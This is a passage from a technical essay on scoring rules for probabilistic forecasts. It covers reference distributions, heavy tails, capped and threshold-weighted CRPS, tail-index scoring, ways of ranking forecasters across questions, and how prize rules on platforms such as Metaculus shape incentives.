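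This matters more as developers tune models to the score. According to *SEEPS4ALL* (Ben-Bouallègue, Prieto-Nemesio and colleagues, 2026), SEEPS is one of ECMWF's supplementary headline scores, and recent studies use it as a standard measure for machine-learning weather models. In the paper's example, for Europe in summer 2024, ECMWF's machine-learning system scored better than its physics-based one at every range up to ten days. A better SEEPS can come from better information or from a shift towards crossing points, and the average score alone doesn't distinguish them.

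Taggart and Loveday suggest naming the statistic first and then choosing a penalty that is consistent with it. For the median, LEPS already works. For the mean, they propose

$$G(x)-G(y)+G'(x)\,(y-x),$$

where $G$ is a smooth curve fitted to past rainfall. This is also free of units, grows much more slowly than squared error after a large miss, and gives the same best report in every climate.

### Zeros, records and missing references

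At Sydney Airport, 64.8% of days between 1929 and 2025 had no rain. If the evaluator gives a dry day the value $G(0)=0.648$, the percentile scale runs only from 0.648 to 1. A forecaster who reports the reference distribution then has an expected CRPS of 0.047, compared with 0.167 for a quantity with a continuous distribution, so rain in Sydney would count for about a quarter as much as cargo. Placing dry days at the midpoint of their range, 0.324, raises the expected CRPS to 0.121. Both choices keep the score proper. With the midpoint, however, forecasting a trace of rain on a dry day gives a CRPS of at least 0.324, so the evaluator's definition of "dry" matters a lot.

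Because of the lump, the diagonal score also no longer treats constant forecasts equally. In Sydney, there is no amount of rain for which the chance of getting that much or less is 30%, so no threshold exists at that level. Taggart and Loveday restore equal treatment by averaging only over levels from 0.648 upwards.

A reference made directly from past data gives every value above the record a percentile of 1. If a port has never handled more than 5 million tonnes, forecasts of 6 million and 60 million get the same score, and the score is no longer strictly proper for anyone who thinks a new record is possible. For a port that grows every year, most outcomes may be above the previous record. A fitted curve has no upper limit, but it becomes very flat at high values, so large errors there get small penalties. With the lognormal reference used for Ana and Ben, the penalty for forecasting 8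 million tonnes when the port handles 16 million is 0.006. The penalty for forecasting 1.8 million when it handles 2 million is 0.07, eleven times as much.

Weather services can build good references because they have long records. Rodwell and colleagues require at least 150 daily observations for each station and month, and SEEPS4ALL uses 30 years of data. A question about the deaths in one plane crash has no such history. The evaluator could use the death tolls of earlier crashes, but would have to decide which crashes are similar enough. Ranking the outcomes of the evaluation itself isn't safe, because the scale would then depend on the answer being forecast.

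Without a historical record, the evaluator has to invent a reference distribution $G$, and some familiar methods do this implicitly. If $G$ is uniform over a preset range of width $R$, LEPS is the absolute error divided by that width, $\lvert x-y\rvert/R$. If $G$ is uniform on a log scale from $A$ to $B$, LEPS is the log error divided by $\ln(B/A)$. Dividing by a range or taking logarithms therefore weights errors as if the quantity had a particular history, and the evaluator can check before the questions open whether that history is plausible.

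## Heavy tails and rare extreme outcomes

Suppose the firm sells a patent and earns 205 million dollars in a year for which the forecaster expected 5 million, with a standard deviation of 20 million. This one question may dominate her average score, to an extent that depends on the scoring rule.

### How fast penalties grow

Her profit forecast is normal, so its logarithmic score is a constant plus half the square of the outcome's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. When the outcome is far from the mean, the CRPS is close to that distance in original units minus 11.3 million. The score of her 90% interval rises by 20 for each unit the outcome falls outside it.

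| Profit (millions of dollars) | Standard deviations from the mean | Logarithmic score | CRPS | 90% interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 4.4 | 12 | 66 |
| 105 | 5 | 16.4 | 89 | 1,408 |
| 205 | 10 | 53.9 | 189 | 3,408 |

Penalties grow much more slowly on a log scale. If the port handled 20 million tonnes, ten times her median, the CRPS of her cargo forecast would be 17 million tonnes on the original scale and 2.0 on the log scale. At 200 million tonnes, the scores would be 197 million tonnes and 4.3.

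Bolin and Wallin call a score robust if, for any given forecast, the penalty stays below some limit however extreme the outcome $y$ is. If the penalty instead grows like $\lvert y\rvert^{\alpha}$, they call $\alpha$ the score's sensitivity for that forecast, and the sensitivity index is the highest $\alpha$ over all the forecasts considered. For a normal forecast, $\alpha$ is 2 under the logarithmic score and 1 under the CRPS. For a Laplace forecast, which has fatter, exponential tails, $\alpha$ is 1 under both scores.

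Their example has two models and two variables. Model A forecasts the first variable as normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, and the second with mean 5 and standard deviation 0.8. Model B forecasts the first with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and the second with mean 4.9 and standard deviation 0.85. A is much sharper on the first variable. The outcomes are 0 and 0.5, so both models miss badly on the second.

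| Score | A, first variable | B, first variable | A, second variable | B, second variable | A, average | B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.002 | 0.02 | 4.05 | 3.92 | 2.02 | 1.97 |
| Logarithmic score | −3.69 | −1.38 | 16.5 | 14.15 | 6.42 | 6.38 |
| Scaled CRPS | −1.53 | −0.38 | 4.93 | 4.57 | 1.70 | 2.09 |

If the second outcome had been 5, A would have won under all three scores. The outlier, 0.5, makes B win under the CRPS and the logarithmic score. Bolin and Wallin regard this as the wrong choice, and they are clearly right if 0.5 is a recording error. If 0.5 is a real outcome, the case for A is weaker, because B gave it nearly eleven times as much density as A did.

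The scaled CRPS picks A because it gives the first variable more weight, not because it is robust. It has the same sensitivity index as the CRPS, and an outcome of −12 for the second variable would make it pick B too.

### Beliefs with an infinite mean

For some quantities, such as damage from disasters, a forecaster may reasonably believe that no finite mean exists. Suppose she thinks the year's worst cyberattack will cost at least 1 million dollars, and that the chance of it costing more than $x$ million is $1/x$. Her forecast is a Pareto distribution with a median of 2 million and a 95% quantile of 20 million, and it gives a 0.1% chance to more than 1 billion. Each tenfold range of outcomes, such as 10 to 100 million or 100 million to 1 billion, adds 2.3 million to the mean, so the mean is infinite.

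If she reports this belief and the damage is $y$ million, her CRPS is

$$\int_1^y\left(1-\frac1x\right)^2dx+\int_y^\infty\frac{1}{x^2}\,dx=y-2\ln y.$$

This penalty is finite for every outcome, but its expected value is infinite because the expected value of $y$ is infinite. The same is true of absolute error and the interval score. Since every report has an infinite expected penalty, the forecaster has no best report in the usual sense.

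Differences between penalties still work. The absolute errors of two median reports, 2 million and 3 million, can never differ by more than 1 million. Integrating the slope of the expected penalty, $2(F(x)-\tau)$, with $\tau=\frac12$ gives the expected difference:

$$\int_2^3\left(1-\frac2x\right)dx=1-2\ln1.5=0.19.$$

Her penalty is on average 190,000 dollars higher if she reports 3 million than if she reports her true median. For full distributions, the expected extra CRPS from reporting $F$ when she believes $G$ is the integral of $(F-G)^2$. This is 0.61 million dollars if she reports that the value is certain to be 2 million. An evaluator can therefore compare forecasters who answered the same questions by averaging the differences between their penalties, even though each forecaster's own average penalty never converges as she answers more such questions.

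Software often estimates the CRPS from random draws as the average distance from a draw to the outcome, minus half the average distance between two draws. If the forecast has an infinite mean, the expected values of both averages are infinite, so the estimate varies widely from run to run. Integrating the cumulative distribution usually avoids this. But if the chance of exceeding $x$ falls no faster than $1/\sqrt{x}$, the CRPS itself is infinite for every outcome.

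These problems disappear on a log scale. The logarithm of the damage follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so her expected log error is 0.69 if she reports the median. Her expected CRPS is 0.5, less than twice the 0.28 she expects for cargo. Her expected logarithmic score is also finite, and equals 2 when damage is measured in millions.

### Caps and deletions

Evaluators often respond to outliers by capping the penalty after computing it, which encourages forecasters to misreport their beliefs. For example, if the CRPS is capped at 5, a forecaster who believes there is a 60% chance of 0 and a 40% chance of 20 expects a lower penalty from reporting that 0 is certain than from reporting those probabilities.

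Bolin and Wallin cap the distances inside the CRPS instead. With $g_c(x,y)$ equal to $\lvert x-y\rvert$ or $c$, whichever is smaller, the penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}\,g_c(X,y)-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,g_c(X,X'),$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. With $c=5$, her honest report has an expected penalty of 1.2, and claiming certainty of 0 costs 2.0. The cap now reduces the charge for a miss and the credit for stated spread together, so honesty stays optimal. The general proof uses the fact that $\frac12\max(c-\lvert x-y\rvert,0)$ is a valid covariance function, of the kind statisticians use for correlations that vanish beyond a certain distance. The penalty can't exceed $c$, so it is robust, and its expected value is finite even for the cyberattack belief.

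They repeated their spatial simulation with a large random error added to one measurement. This made every score more likely to pick the wrong model, but the effect was smaller for the capped scores. For data with such errors, they recommend a scaled CRPS with capped distances.

A fixed cap protects only against outliers that are large in absolute terms. If $c$ is 1 million tonnes for every port, the cap affects ordinary years at the first port, where the standard deviation is about 1.2 million, but has no effect at the second, where it is 0.1 million, until the outcome is ten standard deviations away. The cap should depend on each question's true spread, which nobody knows in advance. Bolin and Wallin therefore leave open how to construct a proper score that protects against outliers relative to each question's own scale. They suggest taking $c$ from a reference forecast but consider this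 problematic too.

The question still seems open. *Fast and robust cross-validation-based scoring rule inference for spatial statistics* (2024) compares the common scores for normal models and finds that only the CRPS with a fixed cap is robust. The density floor on Metaculus partly addresses the problem for the logarithmic score by limiting how far a penalty can exceed the baseline's on any question, but someone has to supply a sensible baseline.

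Deleting outliers gives some outcomes a weight of zero, which shifts the best report just as the weights in percentage error do. Suppose the evaluator announces that years above 5 million tonnes won't count. The forecaster gives such years a 3.3% chance, but her best report now gives them no chance, and its 95% quantile drops from 4.55 to 4.0 million tonnes. Removing a record because the port has published a correction is different, because the uncorrected record was never the quantity she was forecasting.

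### The forecaster's dilemma

In public debate, people often do the opposite and judge forecasts only on the extreme cases. After the 2008 financial crisis, journalists credited the economists who had predicted it with superior skill. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The scientists were later acquitted. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasts this way rewards people who always predict calamity.

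In the simulation, a number $\mu$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/3, and the outcome comes from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 2/3. A perfect forecaster knows $\mu$. An unconditional forecaster always gives the long-run distribution, and an "extremist" knows $\mu$ but always adds 2.5 to it. These are the average absolute errors over 10,000 outcomes.

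| Forecaster | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist's forecasts are by far the worst overall but the best for extreme outcomes. Two thirds of the variance is unpredictable, so an extreme outcome usually comes from a moderately high $\mu$ and a lot of luck. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecast averages only 0.67 and the extremist's averages 3.17, which is slightly closer.

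Selecting cases by the forecast instead avoids this problem. Among the occasions when each forecaster predicted an extreme, the perfect forecaster's predictions will be right on average and the extremist's will be much too high.

Scoring only extreme outcomes also distorts forecasts given as full distributions. If the evaluator scores only years in which cargo exceeds 4 million tonnes, the forecaster does best by giving no probability to anything less, even though she thinks such years have only an 8.3% chance. Trained models can pick up the same bias. In *Improving Probabilistic Forecasts of Extreme Wind Speeds*, Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2025) fitted a model for correcting wind speed forecasts at 124 British weather stations, using a CRPS that gave more weight to windy outcomes. On observations above the 90th percentile, its CRPS was 26% better than that of a model trained on the ordinary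 CRPS. But it predicted strong winds far too often, and its probabilities of exceeding the threshold were 18% worse under the Brier score, the squared difference between a probability and the result (0 or 1).

### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

The threshold-weighted CRPS emphasises extremes without this flaw. It keeps only the part of the CRPS integral above a threshold $t$ that the evaluator chooses in advance:

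$$\int_t^\infty\big(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{x\ge y\}\big)^2\,dx,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{x\ge y\}$ is 1 if $x$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. Wessel and colleagues show that this equals the ordinary CRPS after replacing every value below $t$ with $t$, in both the forecast and the outcome. Quiet years therefore still count, because a forecaster who predicted an extreme pays for the false alarm.

Suppose an alarmist claims to be certain that cargo will exceed 4 million tonnes, and spreads the probability above that level in the same proportions as the forecaster does. When $t$ is 4 million, the penalties in tonnes are as follows.

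| Report | Cargo below 4 million | Cargo of 5 million | Expected penalty under her belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 4,000 | 895,000 | 90,000 |
| Alarmist | 554,000 | 242,000 | 556,000 |

The alarmist still scores better in the extreme year, but now scores much worse in the other years. The score is proper but not strictly proper, because it does not depend on how a forecaster divides the probability below the threshold. An evaluator who also cares about the rest of the distribution can add the ordinary CRPS.

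Wessel and colleagues also trained their wind models on the threshold-weighted score. With the threshold at the 90th percentile, this improved the weighted score by only about 1.3% on new data and made the ordinary CRPS 3.6% worse for one family of distributions. Training on the ordinary CRPS plus 20 times the weighted score kept most of the gain and made the ordinary CRPS only 1.6% worse. The gains were consistent only when the training data pooled many stations.

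The threshold has a unit, so an evaluator whose questions differ in unit or scale needs a separate threshold for each one. A threshold of 4 million tonnes would give the small jetty a penalty of almost zero every year. Even with suitable thresholds, the score is in tonnes or dollars, so big ports count for more. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues therefore apply the scaled CRPS to the censored values. They call the resulting property local tail-scale invariance, meaning that proportionally equal errors about the region above the threshold receive the same penalty at every scale. They used the score to evaluate models of water levels in the Great Lakes and yearly maximum rainfall in the northeastern United States.

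Dividing by the stated spread has the same drawback here as it did for bridges that almost never collapse, and censoring makes it worse. If a forecaster gives probability $p$ to the outcome exceeding the threshold by some amount, and it does, her penalty is roughly $1/(2p)$. That is about 50 if she gave it a 1% chance and about 500 if she gave it 0.1%.

### What a score can learn about a tail

Insurers and engineers often want to know how heavy a tail is, as well as how a forecast did above some threshold. The usual measure is the tail index $\gamma$, for which the chance of exceeding a large $x$ falls like $x^{-1/\gamma}$. The cyberattack belief has an index of 1, and the mean is finite only if the index is below 1. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that no penalty makes the true index the unique best report.

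No score can make the true tail index the unique best report for every belief. Suppose one did, and consider a mixture of two beliefs with tail indices of 0.2 and 0.5, where the heavier-tailed belief has weight $\lambda$. For any $\lambda > 0$, the mixture has an index of 0.5, because the heavier tail dominates far enough out. The expected advantage of reporting 0.5 instead of 0.2 is negative under the lighter-tailed belief and positive under the heavier-tailed one. Under the mixture, it is the weighted average of the two, so it rises linearly with $\lambda$ and is zero at some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The two reports tie there even though the true index is 0.5, which contradicts the assumption.

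Collecting full distributions doesn't solve this problem. If a forecaster mixes a 0.1% share of a much heavier-tailed distribution into her forecast, her density stays at least 99.9% of what it was everywhere. Her logarithmic score can therefore worsen by at most about 0.001, while her tail index can rise to any higher value. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that, under any proper score, forecasts with very different tails can have almost equal expected penalties. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) strengthens this result and finds no benefit in using proper scores to assess tail behaviour. It recommends checking calibration on the outcomes above a high threshold. The number of these outcomes should match the number the forecasts implied, and their PIT values within the forecast's own tail should be uniform.

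Ólafsdóttir and colleagues think this proves less than it seems to. Mixing in a tiny share of a very wide distribution can also raise the variance to any value, yet nobody concludes that scores are useless for ordinary forecasts. The limit comes from the amount of data. With 100 outcomes and a 0.1% share, there is a 90% chance that the extra component produced none of them, in which case no method could detect it. Next year's highest water level and the amount by which floods will exceed a threshold are observable quantities, so an evaluator can score forecasts of them like any others. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) warns that forecasts with similar expected scores can have different tails, and that judging rare events can take very large samples.

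Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, accept the impossibility result and change what they score. From $n$ outcomes they take the $k$ largest and divide each by the next largest one. If the tail follows a power law, these ratios approximately follow a Pareto distribution that depends only on $\gamma$. Its logarithmic score for a ratio $r$ is

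$$\ln\gamma+\left(1+\frac1\gamma\right)\ln r.$$

The average penalty is lowest when $\gamma$ equals the average of $\ln r$, which is the Hill estimator, a standard estimate of the tail index. The earlier result does not apply to this method because the threshold rises as data accumulate, so the method uses observations further and further into the tail. The CRPS also works on these ratios, but only for tail indices below 1.

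The method needs a great deal of data. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger simulated outcomes with a true index of 1 and scored the candidates 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 1.5. With 1,000 outcomes, the score didn't reliably pick the right one. With 100,000, it always did for one type of distribution, but for another it did so only when they used a small share of the largest outcomes. In a set of 1,340 American car injury claims, indices of 0.8 and 1 tied for the best score. The mean is finite at 0.8 but infinite at 1, so the data couldn't show which is true, and the difference matters a lot to an insurer.

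The ratios have no unit, so they may suit a set of questions with different units, but the theory assumes many outcomes of one kind. A question about next year's cargo at one port has only one outcome, so an evaluator who pools ratios from cargo, bridges and profit has to assume that all three have similar tails.

### When the forecast is the outlier

Extreme penalties can also occur when the outcome is ordinary but the forecast is extreme. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026), a May 2026 paper from the Forecasting Research Institute, found this in language models. It scored up to 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and ranked them by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The models gave five quantiles, from 10% to 90%, for questions about simulated strategy games from ForecastBench-Sim.

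At the shortest horizon, more capable models had better CRPS, with a rank correlation of +0.67. At the longest horizon, they had worse CRPS, with a correlation of −0.42 (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02). They did better on yes/no questions about the same worlds, with a correlation of +0.45 under the Brier score. The type of question doesn't explain the difference. Merrill and colleagues took the quantile forecasts for four quantities that often fall, such as treasuries and territory, and turned them into yes/no forecasts of whether the outcome would exceed its median. More capable models did better on these yes/no forecasts (+0.50) but had worse CRPS on the original quantile forecasts (−0.51).

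More capable models can score worse because of their upper tails. They detect accelerating growth and raise their 90% quantiles to follow it, so when the growth breaks, the outcome falls far below those quantiles. The correlation between capability and forecast accuracy was −0.62 in simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until an intervention, compared with +0.61 in series that grew linearly and then crashed. The pattern also appeared in 1,339 measles seasons in American states from 1928 to 1962, which the researchers hadn't selected for severity, where the correlation fell from +0.64 two weeks ahead to −0.41 twenty weeks ahead. It didn't appear for influenza, which overshoots much less.

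A yes/no score is bounded, which limits the damage from bad data but also limits the penalty for absurd forecasts. If the question is whether cases will exceed 500 and they don't, forecasts of a thousand and a billion get the same penalty.

The reversal is not explained by the CRPS giving more weight to quantities with larger scales, because it persists when the scores are normalised. With a normalised CRPS, the correlation for the four game quantities at the longest horizon is −0.49. For twelve episodes of hyperinflation, where the researchers divided each score by the scale of the series, it is −0.59. The evidence from the games is weaker than the headline result suggests, though, because without treasuries, the most volatile quantity, the correlation across the remaining quantities is −0.26 and no longer statistically significant.

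Dividing by a constant doesn't change the penalty for an overshoot relative to an undershoot on the same question. Taking logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes would change it, but Merrill and colleagues don't report testing this. In one experiment comparing four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, they take logarithms of the CRPS values, and the failure remains significant. But the logarithm of a CRPS is a different, improper score.

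Their other results suggest that the answer would vary by dataset. For measles sixteen weeks ahead, they calculated Brier scores at nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual case counts, and more capable models did better at every one. The CRPS is the sum of Brier scores over all possible thresholds, so the reversal must come mainly from thresholds higher than nearly all the actual counts. On a log scale, each threshold $x$ has a weight of $1/x$, which would shrink the contribution of those high thresholds and might remove the reversal.

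The conclusion would probably still hold for the most explosive series. Claude Opus 4.6's median forecast for Brazilian prices was about seven million times too high, a log error of 15.8. In the artificial epidemics, populations had at most a million people, but the larger Llama model's average CRPS at the longest horizon was $3.9\times10^{54}$ after post-training (the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant). That average is meaningless, but the median penalty was also 34 times that of the same model before post-training.

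If the reversal vanished on a log scale, more capable models would be better at judging proportional growth and worse only in absolute terms. Their larger absolute errors would matter to a hospital paying for empty beds, but much less to an early warning system. If the reversal remained on a log scale, the more capable models' forecasts of such series would be worse for both users, and the yes/no benchmarks used in most evaluations of language models would fail to measure a real decline in skill. In either case, it is sensible to follow Merrill and colleagues' recommendation to report at least one score that covers the whole distribution alongside any yes/no score.

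## Combining scores from many questions into a ranking

After scoring every question, the evaluator has a table with a row for each question and a column for each forecaster, which must be combined into a ranking. A bad method of combining the scores can lose the benefits of using a proper score.

If proper penalties are combined in a weighted sum, with weights fixed in advance, forecasters minimize their expected total by reporting honestly. This holds even if the questions are related, because each report affects only its own term in the sum. It also holds for the mean, which weights every question equally. Medians, ranks and ratios can reward dishonest reports because they don't split into a separate term for each question.

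Ranking forecasters by how many questions they win can reward dishonest reports. Suppose two forecasters share the same belief about the cargo, the evaluator asks for the 99% quantile, and the lower quantile score wins the question. The honest report is 6.40 million tonnes. If one forecaster reports it, the other can report 6.39 million and win 99% of the time. The first can then undercut her in turn, and each gains by going lower until they reach the median, 2 million. Reports move to the median in the same way at every quantile level, so the evaluator would learn only the median.

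### Means against ranks, medians and ratios

Counting wins can also fail when nobody is trying to exploit it. Corani, Damato and colleagues (2026), in *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series*, compared two models of a quantity that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One model was correct, and the other was too narrow, with a standard deviation of 0.85. They drew 100,000 test sets of 4, 28 or 100 outcomes, calculated each model's average quantile score on every set, and combined the results in several ways.

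These results are for the 99% quantile, with the correct model's figure first. The last column is the geometric mean of the ratio of the narrow model's score to the correct model's.

| Outcomes per test set | Mean score | Average rank | Median score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05 / 0.06 | 1.91 / 1.09 | 0.047 / 0.042 | 0.934 |
| 28 | 0.05 / 0.06 | 1.58 / 1.42 | 0.048 / 0.045 | 1.024 |
| 100 | 0.05 / 0.06 | 1.37 / 1.63 | 0.050 / 0.054 | 1.061 |

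The correct model does better on the mean at every test-set length. The narrow model does better on the average rank and the median at 4 and 28 outcomes, and on the ratio at 4 outcomes. With only two models, ranking by the share of test sets won gives the same order as ranking by average rank. The narrow model's average rank of 1.09 means that it won 91% of the sets.

This happens because the scores are very skewed. The correct 99% quantile is 2.33 and the narrow model's is 1.98. When an outcome falls below both, the narrow model's loss is 0.007 lower, and when it falls above both, the narrow model's loss is 0.69 higher, which is 99 times as much. Only 2.4% of outcomes exceed 1.98, so 91% of the four-outcome test sets contain none, and the narrow model has the lower loss in all of those. Its rare large losses make it about 8% worse on average, but ranks don't reflect the size of the difference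 between scores.

Ranks are more trustworthy with longer test sets, because most sets of 100 outcomes contain at least one above 1.98. Adding more series doesn't help, since 100,000 weren't enough. Ranks are least trustworthy for one-off questions, such as next year's cargo at one port, because the test set has only one outcome.

The problem is milder for the CRPS, which is less skewed. With the CRPS, the average rank favored the correct model at every length. The geometric mean of ratios still slightly favored the narrow model on sets of four (0.995), which fits Bosse and colleagues' finding that the logarithm of the CRPS rewards overconfidence.

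Corani and colleagues found the same pattern in real sales data. On 30,490 series from the M5 competition, they compared a Poisson model with a negative binomial one, which allows for bigger spikes in demand. At the 97.5% quantile, the Poisson model had the better average rank on short test sets, and the negative binomial had the better one on long test sets. At the 99.5% quantile, the Poisson had the better average rank at every length up to the maximum of 28 days. The negative binomial had the better mean scaled score at both quantiles and every length.

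Corani and colleagues also tried three scaling factors: the average day-to-day change in past sales, the average past sales, and the score that the distribution of past sales would have earned as a forecast. All three led to the same choices, in the main collection of series and in two smaller ones. This partly answers the objection that averaging depends on an arbitrary scaling factor. But the test involved only two models and one kind of quantity, and cargo, bridges and profit differ much more than the sales of different products do. Corani and colleagues recommend checking the result with at least two factors. They can't be certain that the negative binomial is the better model, though the average rank shifted in its favour as the test sets got longer.

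A single huge error can't dominate ranks, which is why Armstrong and Collopy got steadier rankings from counting wins than from squared errors. But a steady ranking can be consistently wrong, as it was in the simulation above. Ranks suit a user who only cares which forecaster is closer more often.

Average ranks also depend on who else takes part. Suppose Ana beats Ben on three questions out of five, so her average rank is 1.4 and his is 1.6. Cleo then joins and comes last on the three questions Ana wins and second on the two Ben wins. Ana's average rank becomes 1.8 while Ben's stays at 1.6, so Ben now leads, although neither changed a forecast.

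Some evaluators standardize instead. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts each forecaster's Brier score from the average on that question and divides by the standard deviation of all forecasters' scores. Subtracting the average is harmless, but the standard deviation depends on the outcome. If most forecasts are close to 10%, the scores are about nine times as spread out when the event happens as when it doesn't, so a "yes" outcome gets about a ninth of the weight of a "no". A forecaster who believes 10% would then do best by reporting about 1%. This distortion probably matters little in research on past tournaments, but standardized scores would be a bad way to award prizes.

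### When forecasters answer different questions

Few tournaments get an answer from everyone on every question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) estimates that question difficulty accounts for 62% of the variance in performance on a set of yes/no questions. Murphy's forecasting agent scored 73.3 on an index where higher is better, and Grok 4.20 scored 70.5, but Grok had answered only one of the two batches of questions. Murphy's agent scored 71.9 on that batch, so half of the gap came from the choice of questions. The other half wasn't statistically significant.

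Forecasters who pick their own questions can exploit this. Suppose the evaluator ranks by average CRPS on a log scale, where lower is better, and our forecaster's average so far is 0.10. She expects to score 0.028 on the second port, with its long contracts, and 0.282 on the first. To improve her ranking, she should answer the question about the second port and skip the first, even if she knows a lot about that port.

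*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) proves the equivalent result for yes/no questions. To protect her average, a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.09 should skip every event whose probability is between 10% and 90%, even if she knows that probability exactly. Any forecast between 30% and 70% would worsen her average whatever the outcome.

Peer scores compare each forecaster with the others who answered the same question. On Metaculus, the peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's, and higher is better. This cancels the unit, as subtracting a reference forecast's score does, and forecasters still score best on average by reporting what they believe. The peer scores on each question add up to zero.

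If only our forecaster and her rival forecast the cargo, and it turns out to be 2.3 million tonnes, she beats him by 0.664. On Metaculus' scale for numerical questions, she gets about +33 and he gets about −33.

The organiser still has to choose between adding and averaging scores. Adding them rewards forecasters for answering more questions. Sempere and Lawsen show that, under the Brier score, the crowd's average forecast never scores worse than its members do on average, so a forecaster who knows nothing can collect points by copying it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a similar complaint about Metaculus' older points system, under which some forecasts gained points even if they were as wrong as possible.

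Averaging brings back the incentive to be selective, because a forecaster should answer only where she expects to beat the crowd by more than usual. If the crowd gives an event 5% and she is certain it won't happen, she can beat the crowd's Brier score by less than 0.01. Sempere and Lawsen observed that good forecasters beat the crowd by about 0.05 on average, so answering this question would lower a good forecaster's average even if she were certain of the outcome.

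According to its *Medals FAQ*, Metaculus has one leaderboard that ranks people by their average peer score, weighted by how long their forecasts stood, and another that ranks them by their total baseline score. In the discussion under *Metaculus introduces new forecast scores, new leaderboard*, Metaculus acknowledged that copying the crowd would earn a high total. It hides the crowd's forecast for a period after some questions open, which limits copying.

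Peer scores also depend on how skilled the other forecasters are, so a score of zero against experts may reflect more skill than +20 against beginners. Sempere and Lawsen point out that a forecaster could raise her relative score by submitting bad forecasts from extra accounts.

Epidemic forecasters often use pairwise comparison. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* describes a method that takes every pair of models and divides one model's average penalty by the other's, counting only the quantities that both forecast. A model's relative skill is the geometric mean of its ratios.

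Suppose one model forecasts both ports, with average penalties of 600,000 tonnes for the first and 60,000 for the second, and another model forecasts only the second, with an average penalty of 70,000. The raw averages are 330,000 and 70,000, which makes the first model look much worse. The pairwise comparison uses only the second port, which both models forecast, and there the first model's average penalty is 14% lower. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) notes that if no forecasts are missing, the method reduces to dividing each model's average by a baseline's.

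This method corrects for differences in difficulty, but a model still benefits from forecasting only the questions where it does better than other models, because its comparisons cover only those questions. The ratios distort incentives when two models share few questions, for the same reason that skill scores do. All the scores must also have the same sign, which rules out the logarithmic score and the scaled CRPS for most mixed sets. Within each pair, the evaluator averages raw penalties, so forecasts of cargo and bridge collapses need separate comparisons or a common scale.

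### Prizes for the best score

Under a proper score, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting honestly. If a prize goes to the forecaster with the lowest penalty, a different report can give a better chance of winning.

Suppose three forecasters have the same belief about the cargo, and the one with the smallest absolute error wins. If all three report their median, 2 million tonnes, each has a one-in-three chance of winning. If one of them reports 1.99 million instead, her expected error hardly changes, but she wins whenever the cargo is below 1.995 million, which she thinks has almost a 50% chance. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) use the same argument in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* for a quantity that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

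Contestants do think this way. Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. The winner modeled both the basketball games being forecast and the entries rivals would submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament of five numerical questions, in which a forecaster who knew the true distributions competed against 30 others under Metaculus' scoring at the time. When she reported honestly, she finished in the top three only 13.5% of the time, not much more than the 9.7% expected by chance. Shifting and widening her forecast on one question raised this to 16.2%, and changing the spread of two forecasts raised it to 17.3%. After about ten questions, there was much less to gain from distorting one of them.

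Asking many questions does not always make honest reporting the best way to win a forecasting competition, though organisers often assume it does. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves this with an example in which every event has a true probability of either 10% or 90%. One forecaster knows which, and the others know nothing and say 50%. With 32 or more events, she is more likely to win if she reports 30% and 70% instead of the true probabilities. This lowers her expected accuracy but makes her score vary less.

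She gains very little from caution, though. Against rivals who all say 50%, she loses if the less likely outcome occurs in more than 30% of the events when her reports are honest, or more than 40% when they are cautious. With 32 events, her chance of losing is about one in 1,200 with honest reports and less than one in 100,000 with cautious ones. But if she is cautious, the organiser who wants to use her forecasts gets probabilities that are 20 points off.

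Monroe and colleagues also prove that two forecasters will report almost honestly if they are closely matched and unsure of each other's reports. They expect exaggeration to persist in a larger group of good forecasters, because each has to beat the best of the others.

### Metaculus' prize rule

Since March 2024, Metaculus has divided tournament prizes among forecasters whose peer scores add up to a positive total. Skipped questions count as zero, and each winner's share of the money is proportional to the square of her total. Sylvain's announcement of the change, *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*, includes a worked example.

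| Forecaster | Total | Total squared | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages +40 on every question | 1,200 | 1,440,000 | $762 |
| Averages +40 on half of the questions | 600 | 360,000 | $190 |
| Averages +10 on every question | 300 | 90,000 | $48 |
| Averages −20 or −50 | negative | | $0 |

Someone who answers half of the questions gets about a quarter of the prize they would have won by answering all of them. Under the previous rule, they would have received about 39%, and a single user sometimes took more than 90% of the prize money.

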